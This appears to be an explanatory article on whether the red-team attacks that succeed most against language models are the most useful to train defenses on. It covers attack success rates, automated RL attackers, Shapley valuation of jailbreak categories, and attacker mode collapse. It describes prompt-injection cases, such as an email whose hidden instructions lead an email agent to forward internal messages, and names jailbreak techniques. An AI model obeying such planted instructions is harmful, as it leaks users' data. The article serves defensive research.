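# Why the Red-Team Findings That Break Models Best May Not Teach Defenses Most

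## Red-teaming, attack success and training on attacks

Red-teaming means attacking an AI model to find inputs that make it misbehave. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, red-team a model before they release it and often afterwards. They also train models on the attacks that worked, hoping the models will resist similar ones. Red teams commonly rank attacks by how often they succeed, but researchers have only recently begun to check whether the most successful attacks are also the most useful to train on.

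The US standards agency NIST's glossary entry *artificial intelligence red-teaming* describes a structured effort to find flaws in an AI system, often in a controlled environment and together with the developer. A person doing this by hand writes an input, checks how the model responds, and tries a different input. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) organized a very large public red-teaming competition, run by the security company Gray Swan. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) reports that 464 red-teamers made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models, and that every model was broken at least once.

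In automated red-teaming, a program, often another language model, runs the same loop. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's version. The researchers give the attacking model a goal, such as getting the target to leak private data, and a tool for querying the target. The attacker writes a draft, sends it, reads the target's response, edits the draft, and submits a final version when it judges the draft good enough or runs out of time. It is trained by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which behavior that earns a numerical reward becomes more likely. The attacker is rewarded for attacks that succeed without breaking the rules on what a realistic attacker could control.

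According to OpenAI's announcement *GPT‑Red* (2026), GPT-Red broke OpenAI's GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios from the Gray Swan competition, compared with 13% for the human red-teamers. GPT-Red's lead probably comes partly from being able to retry. GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker, roughly matched the humans when it wrote a single attack, and did much better when Wallace and colleagues let it query the target. They also caution that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not try.

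A red team's findings serve as evidence about risk and as material for repairs. Sometimes the evidence shows only that a failure can happen, which Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues call an "existence proof" in *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026). At other times the red team wants a number for comparing a model with another model or with its predecessor. As for repairs, OpenAI describes in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) how it uses automated attacks to find and patch weaknesses in its web-browsing product. GPT-Red supplied attacks for training GPT-5.6. OpenAI says it automates partly because human exercises produce valuable examples, but too few and with too little variety to train on.

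Once a developer has trained a model on an attack, the model's resistance to that attack is weak evidence that it will resist new ones, so a fair evaluation needs attacks held out of training. Wallace and colleagues split one set of GPT-Red's attacks this way, training on the half that succeeded less often and saving the stronger half for evaluation.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and tries to get something the model should withhold, such as help with a weapon, by rewording the request, wrapping it in fiction or approaching it indirectly. The model can stay safe simply by refusing. This does not hurt people with legitimate purposes, provided the model does not also start refusing harmless requests that look similar.

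An indirect prompt injection comes from someone other than the user. It targets agents, which are models that carry out tasks in several steps using tools such as email, a browser or a code editor. Anthropic's safety report for its model Claude Fable 5.1 gives the example of an email with hidden instructions to forward a month of internal messages to an outside address. When a user asks the agent to summarize the inbox, the agent reads this email and, if the attack works, forwards the messages as though the user had asked. The attacker doesn't need to know who the user is and can send the same email to a thousand inboxes.

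Refusal is a poor answer here because the user's request is reasonable. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) identifies this as the central difference between the two attacks. An agent that stops work at the first suspicious sentence defeats the attacker but also fails the user. It has to disregard the planted instruction while still using the genuine content around it, which may be in the same document. *PIPETTE* therefore measures three things in a defended agent: how often attackers hijack it, how often it finishes the user's task while under attack, and how often it finishes ordinary tasks when there is no attack.

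Direct prompt injection, in which the user tries to override the developer's instructions to the model, is an intermediate case. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) groups it with jailbreaks because both come from an authenticated user, whereas an indirect injection comes from a source with no authority to give instructions. Most of what follows concerns jailbreaks and indirect injections.

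### Counting successes

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacks, or of attacked tasks, in which the model does what the attacker wanted. The choice between these two measures matters a good deal. Suppose a red team picks ten tasks and runs three attacks, A, B and C, 20 times each against every task, so that each attack gets 200 attempts.

| Attack | Successful attempts (of 200) | Per-attempt ASR | Tasks broken at least once (of 10) | Cumulative ASR |
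|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 6% | 4 | 40% |
| B | 30 | 15% | 2 | 20% |
| C | 4 | 2% | 3 | 30% |

B ranks first by per-attempt ASR. It ranks last by cumulative ASR, the share of tasks that an attack broke at least once, because all 30 of its successes were on two tasks. Both figures are correct, but the per-attempt rate describes an attacker who gets one try, while the cumulative rate describes one who can keep trying unnoticed.

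Cumulative success rates rise quickly with repeated attempts. If attempts on a task are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the probability of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, give an example where p is 1%. After 90 attempts, the probability of at least one success is about 60%, although the attack itself has not improved. Chouldechova and colleagues found a similar effect without using a jailbreak. They sent 160 unaltered test requests from an earlier study to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each, using a setting that makes the model's answers more random. For 83% of the requests, at least one of the 50 answers counted as a success.

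Real attempts rarely all have the same chance of success. Anthropic reports a test in which an automated attacker from Gray Swan had 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. Against Claude Sonnet 5, with step-by-step reasoning on and no injection detectors running, 0.3% of attempts succeeded, breaking 7 of the 40 scenarios. If every attempt had carried the same 0.3% chance, the formula would predict about 18 broken scenarios. The successes were bunched together, as B's were in the table, and seeing this requires both rates.

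Both rates also depend on the attacker. Gray Swan later trained its attacker for longer and on more varied attacks, then ran it on the same 40 scenarios. Against Sonnet 5, the per-attempt rate rose from 0.3% to 19.47%, and the number of broken scenarios rose from 7 to 36. Gray Swan had trained both attackers on these scenarios, an advantage that real attackers seldom have. Still, a defender who had seen only the earlier figures would have greatly overestimated the model's robustness. Worst-case ASR addresses this problem by reporting the highest rate among several different attacks. He et al. use three attacks, one with fixed texts written in advance and two that revise their texts based on the agent's responses.

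In the table, the worst-case cumulative ASR is 40%, from attack A. This can still understate the exposure. If A and C broke entirely different tasks, an attacker who used both could break at least seven of the ten.

All of these rates depend on telling successful attacks from failed ones, and researchers dispute how well the usual automated judges do that.

### Turning attacks into defenses

Safety training on attacks, or adversarial training, takes inputs built to make a model fail and pairs them with correct behavior. In supervised fine-tuning, one way to do this, the developer supplies the response and adjusts the model's weights to make it more probable. For a jailbreak the response can be a refusal, but for an injection it has to complete the user's task. He and colleagues describe how developers run the original agent on a clean inbox and record its actions, then plant the hostile text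 in the inbox and train the agent to take the recorded actions anyway. This method is direct, but the recording doesn't cover what to do once the agent strays from it, and an agent trained this way can start abandoning harmless tasks whose documents contain commands.

Reinforcement learning does without the recording. The agent attempts the contaminated task itself, and the developer scores the outcome. He and colleagues give the usual score as a product:

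reward = (user's task completed) × (1 − attacker's task completed)

Each term is 0 or 1. The agent earns the reward only if it finishes the user's work and leaves the attacker's undone, so blanket refusal earns nothing. The weakness is that very different mistakes all score zero. An agent that ignores the planted text but then gives up scores the same as one that forwards the messages, and the score doesn't show which step went wrong. For jailbreaks, Wallace and colleagues instead use a graded scale that measures how close the answer comes to the most harmful one possible. Training pushes the defender to lower this score and the attacker to raise it.

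In an in-context defense, the developer adds examples of safe behavior to the prompt, the text the model reads before it answers, without changing the model's weights. *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) traces the general idea to work from 2023 that added safety reminders to a model's standing instructions. A more recent use defends against an attack that fills the prompt with demonstrations of a model complying with harmful requests. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) gives a proof that reading such demonstrations is functionally equivalent to fine-tuning the model on harmful data, and concludes that safe demonstrations should have the opposite effect.

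This kind of defense takes few resources and is easy to reverse, but its effect may fade. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) reports that safety text in the prompt worked well in short conversations but lost its effect as the surrounding text grew, until the model did worse than with no safety text. That experiment used written instructions, so it only suggests that examples might fade in the same way.

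### The assumption, and three ways to deny it

All of these methods require someone to choose the attacks. The standard rule for building a training set, according to He and colleagues, is to include any attack that succeeds against the undefended model. This seems sensible, since an attack the model already resists doesn't expose anything to repair. But the rule also makes a red-teamer with a higher success rate look like a better source of training data, because it breaks more tasks and usually fills a larger training set. He and colleagues write that the whole workflow rests on an implicit assumption that such a red-teamer has also uncovered more weaknesses, and that the defended model will be stronger as a result.

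The assumption is that a more successful attack has more training value. An attack's training value is how much adding it to the training data improves a defense against attacks that were not in that data. The comparison can be between single attacks or between the whole outputs of two red-teamers. In the second case, the red-teamer that succeeds more often also delivers more examples, so a better defense might be partly due to the number of examples.

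People who doubt the assumption do so to different degrees. The mildest doubt is that an attack's success does not guarantee its value for training. One clear case is enough to establish this, in which a model trained on a highly successful set of attacks ends up weaker than it would have with a less successful set. He and colleagues word their conclusion this way. Successful attacks could still be the better choice on average, so a developer who accepted this conclusion might keep ranking attacks by ASR but check the results more carefully.

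The larger claim, that an attack's success rate poorly predicts its training value, needs more evidence than a single counterexample. A researcher would have to measure both for many attacks and find that the success rate hardly helps in guessing the training value. If so, a developer with room for a hundred attacks could pick them at random from those that had worked at all, and lose little compared with picking the most successful.

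Or success might lower an attack's training value, so that among otherwise similar attacks, the more successful ones improve the defense less. This is hard to test because the more successful attacks may differ in other ways. If they are also near-copies of one another, a defense trained on them may be weak because of the repetition rather than the success rate. A proper test would hold the number and variety of attacks fixed and change only how often they succeed. A strong negative relationship would also count against the claim that success predicts value poorly, because developers could use the success rate to choose training data by favoring the less successful attacks.

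## How much an attack teaches, and whether its success rate predicts it

Anyone who wants to compare an attack's success with its training value has to put a number on both. The ASR does this for success. For training value, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *How Jailbreak Attacks Inform Safety Alignment*, use a function v(S), where S is a set of attacks. A developer finds v(S) by building a defense from the attacks in S, running held-out attacks against the defended model and scoring the result, so that a higher score means a better defense. With no attacks in the set, v(∅) is the score of the undefended model. If the developer already has the set S, the marginal value of one more attack, a, is

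v(S ∪ {a}) − v(S)

This is the change in the score when the developer adds a and builds the defense again.

An attack here is a method that can produce many prompts, such as role-play, rather than a single prompt. The definition doesn't depend on how the defense works, so a company can calculate v(S) for its own models without revealing its training methods. But when the defense changes the model's weights, each new set requires training and testing another model, and even ten attacks can form 1,024 sets.

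### Why an attack has no fixed value

Researchers estimated the value of ordinary training data before they did so for attacks. Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, wanted a fair way to pay people, such as patients, whose records are used to train a model. They argue that no record has a universal value, because its value depends on the learning method, the measure of performance and the other records in the training set. The value of an attack as training data depends on the same three things.

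Some defense methods get more out of the same examples than others. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) took examples of six jailbreak strategies, had a language model write many more in the same style, and gave the expanded set to five defenses. One defense turned the examples into text-matching rules. Another used them to fine-tune a classifier, a separate model that screens what users send. With a single original example of each strategy, both defenses cut the ASR more than 15-fold on new attacks of the same kind. When Peng and colleagues altered the attacks, for instance by switching to a different cipher, the rules lost much more of their effect than the classifier did. The classifier still reduced the ASR by 93.6%, compared with 99.6% on the unaltered strategies.

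That experiment also shows how much depends on the test attacks, since a developer who never tried the altered versions would have thought the rules nearly as good as the classifier. *AutoRed* (2025) reports a similar effect. Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, was fine-tuned on 2,000 machine-written attacks and improved markedly on a harder set from the same generator, probably because those prompts resembled the training prompts in style. Even a slight change to the test can shift the values of training examples. In *Validation-Induced Shapley Shifts*, Shen, Yang and Liu (2026) added random noise to the test examples for a simple classifier, and the values shrank toward zero although the training data had not changed. The size of the effect may differ for language models, which are far more complicated.

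An attack's success rate also varies between models. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) compared 150 small models, some of which differed only in the random seed used for pretraining, the long first stage of training on a large body of text. The seed sets the model's starting weights and the order of its data. Of 91 jailbreak templates, the same one worked best on both models in only 27% of pairs with different pretraining seeds, compared with 67% of pairs that differed only in the seed of the later safety training. The overall ranking was more stable than the top place. The tenth of prompts that worked best on one model worked only about 7% less often on a model from another pretraining run on the same data.

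Chang and colleagues measured success, but some evidence suggests that training value also varies between models. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) estimates which examples of bad advice do most to make a model misaligned when it trains on them. The most and least influential examples were not the same for every model. The estimates are based on the models' gradients, and checking them would require retraining, which takes a lot of compute.

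Finally, the developer has to decide how heavily to penalize over-refusal. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026), researchers working with the open model OLMo2-7B rewrote the responses in influential training examples to favor refusal. The model became much better at refusing on several safety benchmarks but noticeably worse on XSTest, a set of harmless requests that can look dangerous. These examples would have a high value under a score that counts only blocked attacks, but a negative value if the score gave XSTest enough weight.

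Developers can reduce over-refusal by training on harmless requests alongside attacks. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) mixes attacks one-to-one with harmless prompts that have the same adversarial framing, because fine-tuning on attacks alone causes over-refusal. In *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026), the defender earns a reward for helping with benign requests, which stops it from learning to refuse everything. An attack may therefore be more useful to a developer who also has good harmless examples.

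### Three ways to credit a single attack

Suppose a developer has settled all of this and can calculate v for any set. There are still several ways to decide how much of a defense's quality is due to one attack. Writing N for the full set of n attacks, the two simplest are

single-attack value of a = v({a}) − v(∅)

leave-one-out value of a = v(N) − v(N without a)

An attack's single-attack value is what it is worth to a developer who has no other attacks. Its leave-one-out value is what a developer who has all the attacks would lose by dropping it.

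The Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, covers the cases in between. Imagine adding the attacks one at a time, in every possible order, and noting how much v rises when a arrives. The Shapley value is the average of these rises:

φ(a) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {a}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S that does not contain a, and |S| is the number of attacks in S. The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the attacks in S come before a. The second is the marginal value of a when it is added to S.

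An invented example shows how far these measures can differ. Attacks A and B are near-copies of each other, with ASRs of 80% and 75%. Attack C works differently and has an ASR of only 10%. Let v be the share of held-out attacks that the defense blocks and the undefended model does not, so that v(∅) = 0. The other values are:

| Attacks used | v |
|---|---|
| A | 0.30 |
| B | 0.30 |
| C | 0.25 |
| A and B | 0.32 |
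| A and C | 0.55 |
| B and C | 0.55 |
| A, B and C | 0.57 |

Three attacks can arrive in six orders. In the order A, B, C, attack A adds 0.30, B adds 0.32 − 0.30 = 0.02, and C adds 0.57 − 0.32 = 0.25. The same subtraction for the other orders gives:

| Order | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.25 |
| A, C, B | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.25 |
| B, A, C | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
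| B, C, A | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| C, A, B | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.25 |
| C, B, A | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.25 |

C earns the most credit although it succeeds least. A and B are each worth 0.30 alone, but whichever comes second adds almost nothing, because repeating a strategy teaches the defense little. A developer with room for two attacks who chose by ASR or by single-attack value would pick A and B, the worst pair, worth 0.32 instead of 0.55. C's low ASR doesn't enter the calculation, though, and C would earn the same 0.25 if it succeeded 90% of the time. The example proves that an attack with a higher success rate can be less valuable, but not that weak attacks tend to be valuable.

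Leave-one-out value also ranks C first, at 0.25, but gives A and B only 0.02 each. That is accurate for a developer who drops only one of them, but dropping both would lower v by 0.32, far more than those two figures suggest.

Ghorbani and Zou prefer the Shapley value because it meets three fairness conditions. Data that never changes the result gets a value of zero. Two items that always contribute equally get the same value. And if the overall score is a sum of separate scores, such as one for each test question, an item's value is the sum of its values on each. They prove that only the Shapley formula, up to a constant multiplier, meets all three. With the usual multiplier, the values also add up to the whole improvement, as 0.16, 0.16 and 0.25 add up to 0.57. A value can be negative, as it clearly was for the data from Nottingham when Ghorbani and Zou valued medical data from 22 British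 health centers for predicting colon cancer.

A fair division of credit can still be a poor guide to which items to keep. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks*, give an example with three data holders and a test that draws equally on three sources. In one case, each holder has data from a different source. In the other, the first two holders have identical data covering two sources, and the third has data from the remaining source. Every holder's Shapley value is 1/3 in both cases, so a buyer who saw only those values could not tell which case applied. But in the first case all pairs of holders are equally good, while in the second, the first two score 2/3 together and either of them scores 1 with the third.

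Wang and colleagues prove a general version of this. Unless we know something about the form of v, no rule that uses only Shapley values or only leave-one-out values can guarantee better results than random guessing when comparing two sets. But when a collection contains good and bad items, and swapping a bad item for a good one never hurts, the items with the highest Shapley values form the best set.

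### Ten kinds of jailbreak, ranked twice

Zhou and colleagues applied these ideas to ten categories of jailbreak. The categories include role-play, translation into a less common language, telling the model not to refuse, and optimized suffixes, which are strings of text that a program searches for and adds to the end of a request. Zhou and colleagues call an attack's Shapley value its AttackSHAP score. Their methods for choosing a set of attacks go by the name A-MESS, for Minimal Effective Attack-Subset Selection. They worked with three models, each for a different purpose:

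| Model | Defense | What v measured | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | In-context | Resistance to held-out jailbreaks | Compare ASR with single-attack value |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Adversarial training | Resistance to held-out jailbreaks | Predict v for untested sets |
| Ministral 3 8B | In-context | Resistance to held-out jailbreaks, and over-refusal | Choose sets of two and four attacks |

On Llama 3 8B, Zhou and colleagues first ranked the categories by ASR against the undefended model. They then built ten defenses, each from examples of a single category, and ranked the categories again by how well the defended model resisted held-out jailbreaks. The two rankings were only weakly correlated, with a Spearman correlation of 0.215, where 1 means the same order, 0 means no relationship and −1 means the reverse order. Kendall's correlation, which compares the categories two at a time, was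 0.190. Ignoring ties, two categories picked at random were in the same order in both rankings about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Zhou and colleagues give the figures for three of the categories:

| Category | ASR | Rank by ASR | v with this category alone | Rank by v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimized suffix | 62% | 1 | 0.846 | 7 |
| Telling the model not to refuse | 27% | 2 | 0.904 | 1 |
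| Role-play | 0% | 9 | 0.890 | 2 |

The most successful attack ranked seventh in value, and an attack that never succeeded ranked second. The middle row is less surprising because the second most successful attack was also the most valuable.

### How an attack that never works could help

Because role-play attacks never succeeded, all of their value to the defense must have come from making the model resist other attacks. This is plausible for an in-context defense. *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes the method that Zhou and colleagues used. Wei, Wang and colleagues put one or two plain harmful requests, rather than jailbreaks, in the prompt together with refusals. The open model Vicuna complied with only 1% of such requests without the defense. Even so, one example cut the ASR of optimized suffixes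 developed on other models from 60% to 12%, and two examples cut it to 4%.

The requests in these examples exposed almost no weakness, so the benefit probably came from showing the model a refusal just before it responded. Some attacks largely overcame this defense. When another language model kept rewriting the request, two examples lowered the ASR on Vicuna only from 59% to 48%. The examples lowered the ASR from 95% to 75% against suffixes that a program had optimized with the examples already in place.

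Wei and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation. They treat the model's output as a mixture of a harmful distribution, with weight λ, and a safe distribution, with weight 1 − λ. Each refusal in the prompt shifts the mixture toward the safe distribution. To bring the risk of a harmful answer within ε of the safe distribution's own risk, it is enough to have k examples, where

k ≥ (1/Δ) × [ ln 2 + ln(1/(1 − λ)) + ln(1/ε) ]

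Here Δ measures how clearly the two distributions differ in their responses. In a model with good safety training, λ is close to zero, so the middle term nearly disappears and a few examples can be enough. The formula has no term for how often the example requests succeed. But it rests on strong assumptions, including that the prompt changes only the balance between the two distributions, not the distributions themselves.

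This explains how a failed attack could help, but not why role-play helped more than eight other categories, because the examples in every category include refusals. Perhaps training a model to refuse harmful requests inside a story also helps it refuse requests disguised in other ways, whereas an optimized suffix has little in common with other attacks. Zhou and colleagues do not test such explanations, and role-play's high rank may be partly due to chance.

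An attack with a measured ASR of zero may also still work occasionally. If a red team tries an attack 100 times and it always fails, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) cites earlier statistical work on the wide intervals and unreliable comparisons that small evaluations give. The measured rate applies only to the model tested, and the differences that Chang and colleagues found suggest that the same prompts might sometimes work on another model.

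Developers may still discard such attacks. Peng and colleagues left out any strategy that never succeeded on the model they were defending, which removed one strategy on one model, GPT-4o. The same rule would have removed role-play from Zhou and colleagues' list.

### How much ten categories can show

The correlation of 0.215 is very uncertain because it comes from only ten categories. Fisher's method, a standard approximation, converts a correlation r into

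z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)]

with a standard error of 1/√(n − 3) for n pairs of measurements. For r = 0.215, z is 0.218, and ten categories give a standard error of 0.378. Going 1.96 standard errors in each direction and converting back gives a 95% interval from about −0.48 to 0.74. The method is rough for so few ranks, and it treats the ten categories as a random sample of jailbreaks, which they are not.

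Success would be a good guide to value if the true correlation were at the top of that interval, but at the bottom, a developer would do better to favor the less successful attacks. The ranking test therefore does not establish whether success predicts value poorly, lowers it, or, as is ordinarily assumed, is a fairly good guide to it. If the correlation stayed at 0.215, a study would need about 40 categories to rule out a true correlation of 0.5, and about 84 to rule out zero.

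The fall of optimized suffixes from first place to seventh also reflects a small difference in scores. They scored 0.846 and the best category scored 0.904, so the top seven categories lie within 0.058 of one another. A developer who picked one category by ASR would have given up no more than that. Zhou and colleagues publish these scores without error bars. If a different choice of example prompts moved each score by a few hundredths, the order of the top seven could change completely.

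The result may not extend to training that changes a model's weights, either. Supervised fine-tuning barely adjusts a model on responses it already gives with near certainty, so an attack that the model always refuses could be much less useful there than it was in the prompt. Zhou and colleagues did use adversarial training on Qwen2.5 7B, but they did not report how ASR compared with value in that training. The finding by He and colleagues that success does not guarantee value did come from weight training, but they studied prompt injections.

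The test prompts were new, but they also appear to draw on the same ten categories of attack as the defenses. A ranking based on kinds of attack the defenses did not draw on might look different, and it would be closer to what a developer needs to know before releasing a model.

### Choosing two attacks, or four

Developers usually train on several attacks at once, so a better test of the ASR is whether it helps them choose a good set. Zhou and colleagues tried this on Ministral 3 8B, with room for two or four of the ten categories. They compared five ways of choosing, and numbered the attacks from 0 to 9:

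| How the attacks were chosen | Two attacks | Score | Four attacks | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random (average of five sets) | – | 0.618 | – | 0.534 |
| Highest ASR | 1, 8 | 0.572 | 1, 2, 3, 8 | 0.861 |
| Highest single-attack value | 2, 4 | 0.538 | 0, 2, 4, 5 | 0.545 |
| Highest leave-one-out value | 2, 8 | 0.645 | 2, 7, 8, 9 | 0.562 |
| A-MESS | 1, 2 | 0.854 | 1, 2, 3, 6 | 0.940 |

The undefended model scored 0.196. With two attacks, choosing those with the highest attack success rate (ASR) produced a weaker defense than choosing at random, and a far weaker one than the best pair.

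Choosing by ASR worked much better with four attacks than with two. It reached 0.861, about four-fifths of the way from the random average to A-MESS's 0.940. Three of the four most successful attacks were also in A-MESS's set, including both members of its best pair. Attack 8 seems to have caused much of the low score with two attacks, since swapping it for attack 2 raised the pair's score from 0.572 to 0.854.

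Single-attack value did worse than ASR at both sizes. This complicates the result on Llama 3 8B, where Zhou and colleagues faulted ASR for disagreeing with single-attack value. If single-attack value is a poor guide to good sets of attacks, an attack ranking can disagree with it and still be useful. But the two experiments used different models and scores, so the disagreement might have been smaller on Ministral.

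The greedy version of A-MESS avoids the problem by starting with the best single attack and repeatedly adding whichever attack adds the most value to the set. On Ministral, attacks 2 and 4 had the highest values alone. A-MESS selected only attack 2 of these, so attack 2 must have been the best. The two together scored only 0.538, while adding attack 1 to attack 2 raised the score to 0.854, even though attack 1 was less valuable alone than attack 4. The other version measures v for a sample of sets, trains a small model to predict the rest, and searches its predictions. Both versions selected the same sets.

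These scores depend heavily on how Zhou and colleagues combined resistance and over-refusal:

score = 0.8 × (relative reduction in ASR) + 0.2 × (1 − over-refusal rate)

A model that refused every request would score 0.80, because it would get full marks for resistance and none for helpfulness. That is better than every set in the table except A-MESS's two and the four most successful attacks. A model could get even the best score, 0.940, while refusing up to 30% of the harmless requests in XSTest. The undefended model refused about 2%. A developer who cared more about harmless requests would weight the score differently and might then prefer different attacks.

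The random averages are also unreliable, because Zhou and colleagues sampled only five of the 45 possible pairs and five of the 210 possible sets of four. Random sets of four scored lower than random pairs, which could mean that adding attacks sometimes makes this defense worse, or only that five sets are too few for a reliable average. The small gap between 0.572 for ASR and 0.618 for random pairs is therefore weak evidence that choosing attacks by ASR is worse than choosing them at random.

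Zhou and colleagues tested their methods more thoroughly on artificial data. They generated 90 sets of scores, each covering all 1,048,576 combinations of 20 imaginary attacks. They rated each method on a scale where 0 was the average random set and 100 was the best set of the same size. With a limit of five attacks, choosing by single-attack value rated 47, leave-one-out value 45, the exact Shapley value 67 and greedy A-MESS 83. Zhou and colleagues built in attacks that overlap or work better together, so these figures show how the methods would perform if real attacks behaved that way. The imaginary attacks had no success rates, so the test could not compare these methods with ASR.

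A-MESS has a built-in advantage over the ASR in the Ministral comparison because it chooses attacks by measuring v, which is also the score Zhou and colleagues use to judge the result. Some of its winning margin may come from chance features of the test prompts rather than from a better method, and a fresh set of test attacks would show how much.

Ranking attacks by ASR also takes much less work, because it requires no measurements of v, while greedy selection from ten categories requires 19 to choose two attacks and 34 to choose four. Each measurement means changing a prompt and rerunning the tests for an in-context defense, or training another model for adversarial training. On Qwen2.5 7B, the version of A-MESS that predicts v did well after learning from 150 sets, but each of those sets had required a training run. Its predictions for 150 other sets had a rank correlation of 0.917 with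 the measured scores. On Ministral, a developer without the resources for these measurements would have done quite well by taking the four attacks with the highest ASR, but badly by taking the top two.

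## When thousands of successful attacks are one finding

The ten kinds of jailbreak that Zhou and colleagues compared were different by design, but an automated red-teamer can produce thousands of successful attacks that all use the same strategy in slightly different words. Researchers call this tendency to repeat a few successful strategies mode collapse. A developer who trains on such attacks has a large training set with low strategy coverage, because it lacks most of the strategies attackers could use.

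### Why a trained attacker repeats itself

Suppose an attacker knows two strategies. X works 60% of the time and Y works 50% of the time. If the attacker uses X for a share q of its attacks and Y for the rest, its expected success rate is

0.6q + 0.5(1 − q) = 0.5 + 0.1q

This keeps rising until q reaches 1, so an attacker rewarded only for success does best by dropping Y altogether, even though a defender would want examples of both strategies. If the two strategies worked equally well, every mixture would earn the same reward, and nothing would bring Y back if the attacker happened to drift away from it.

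*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces mode collapse to this objective of maximizing the average reward. Developers often preserve some variety by adding a KL penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. But the penalty only counteracts the objective, and developers have to tune it carefully. The paper proposes dividing the reward for each outcome by the probability that the model produces it, which makes rare successes worth more. In the example above, the attacker would then use X and Y in a ratio of 6 to 5.

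*RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails* (Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) introduces RL-Hammer, a red-teamer for prompt injection, and *PISmith* (Yin, Geng and colleagues, 2026) introduces another, also called PISmith. Each red-teamer writes a group of attacks on the same task, and training makes it more likely to write attacks like those that did better than the group's average. Once a strategy works, it appears more often in the next group, where it succeeds again and becomes more likely still.

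A strong defense can make this worse. Yin and colleagues explain that almost all of the early attacks then fail, so the attacker learns from the few that happen to work, including accidental details of their wording. Its attacks become more alike, which lowers its chance of finding anything new. Eventually the attacks in a group are so similar that the attacker learns almost nothing from comparing them. Yin and colleagues call this entropy collapse, where entropy measures how unpredictable the attacker's next word is.

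PISmith therefore gives the attacker a bonus for entropy. The bonus applies only when entropy falls below a set level, because too much randomness produces gibberish. Its weight, β, depends on r, the share of current attacks that succeed, and on a threshold τ:

β = β_base + (β_max − β_base) × (τ − r)/τ  when r is below τ, and β = β_base otherwise

The pressure to explore is strongest when no attacks succeed and falls to its minimum once enough do. That suits a red-teamer who only needs to break a defense. It falls too early for someone collecting training data because, as He and colleagues point out, the attacker may have found only one working strategy by then.

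Wen and colleagues instead removed the KL penalty, because it slowed the attacker's progress. They also trained RL-Hammer against an easy target and a hard one at the same time, with partial credit for breaking one of them, so that it had some early successes to learn from. It reached an ASR of 98% against GPT-4o, but it tended to settle on a single pattern. In one case it put the same opening and closing sentences around every instruction, and Wen and colleagues note that an attacker could paste in those sentences without using the model. Training runs with different random seeds sometimes settled on different strategies, so a red team could get some variety by training several attackers, though each would need a full training run.

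### Rewards for varied wording

An obvious remedy is to reward the attacker for variety as well as success. Wen and colleagues tried this with several measures of how similar RL-Hammer's attacks are to one another. One measure, BLEU, counts shared words and phrases. Another compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. For a third, a language model judges the similarity. Lower scores mean more variety:

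| Extra reward for | Shared wording (BLEU) | Embedding similarity | Language model's rating | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 100% |
| Less shared wording | 0.02 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 100% |
| Less similar embeddings | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.01 | 99% |
| A lower rating from the language model | 0.32 | 0.66 | 0.00 | 98% |
| Less shared wording and less similar embeddings | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.01 | 97% |

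When Wen and colleagues read the attacks, they found the same underlying strategy repeated, even though each reward had lowered the score it targeted with almost no loss of attack success. The attacker rewarded for different wording changed its capital letters and phrasing. The attacker rewarded for different embeddings put a new irrelevant question in front of the same injection each time. The language model's similarity rating for that second attacker also dropped, from 0.96 to 0.01, so asking a model to judge similarity did not solve the problem. Wen and colleagues read examples rather than counting strategies, so their finding doesn't show how complete the repetition was.

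*Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) had reported much the same with jailbreaks against GPT-4 Turbo. An attacker trained mainly for success succeeded 96% of the time but scored only 0.02 on an embedding-based measure of diversity. The same kind of attacker without this training scored 0.24 and succeeded 1% of the time. Adding a novelty reward from earlier research raised the trained attacker's diversity to 0.08, but its attacks still looked fairly uniform to a human reader.

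Beutel and colleagues then tried to reward differences in style and tactics. They first had a language model write many different goals for the attacker. Two attacks with different goals can have different embeddings even if they use the same trick, so they removed the part of each embedding that reflected the goal. The attacker made several attempts at each goal and received a higher reward when the rest of an attempt's embedding differed from those of its earlier attempts. They also penalized long attacks, because the attacker could otherwise increase diversity by adding arbitrary text. Style diversity rose to 0.48, compared with 0.05 for the attacker trained mainly for success, while the ASR fell to 79%.

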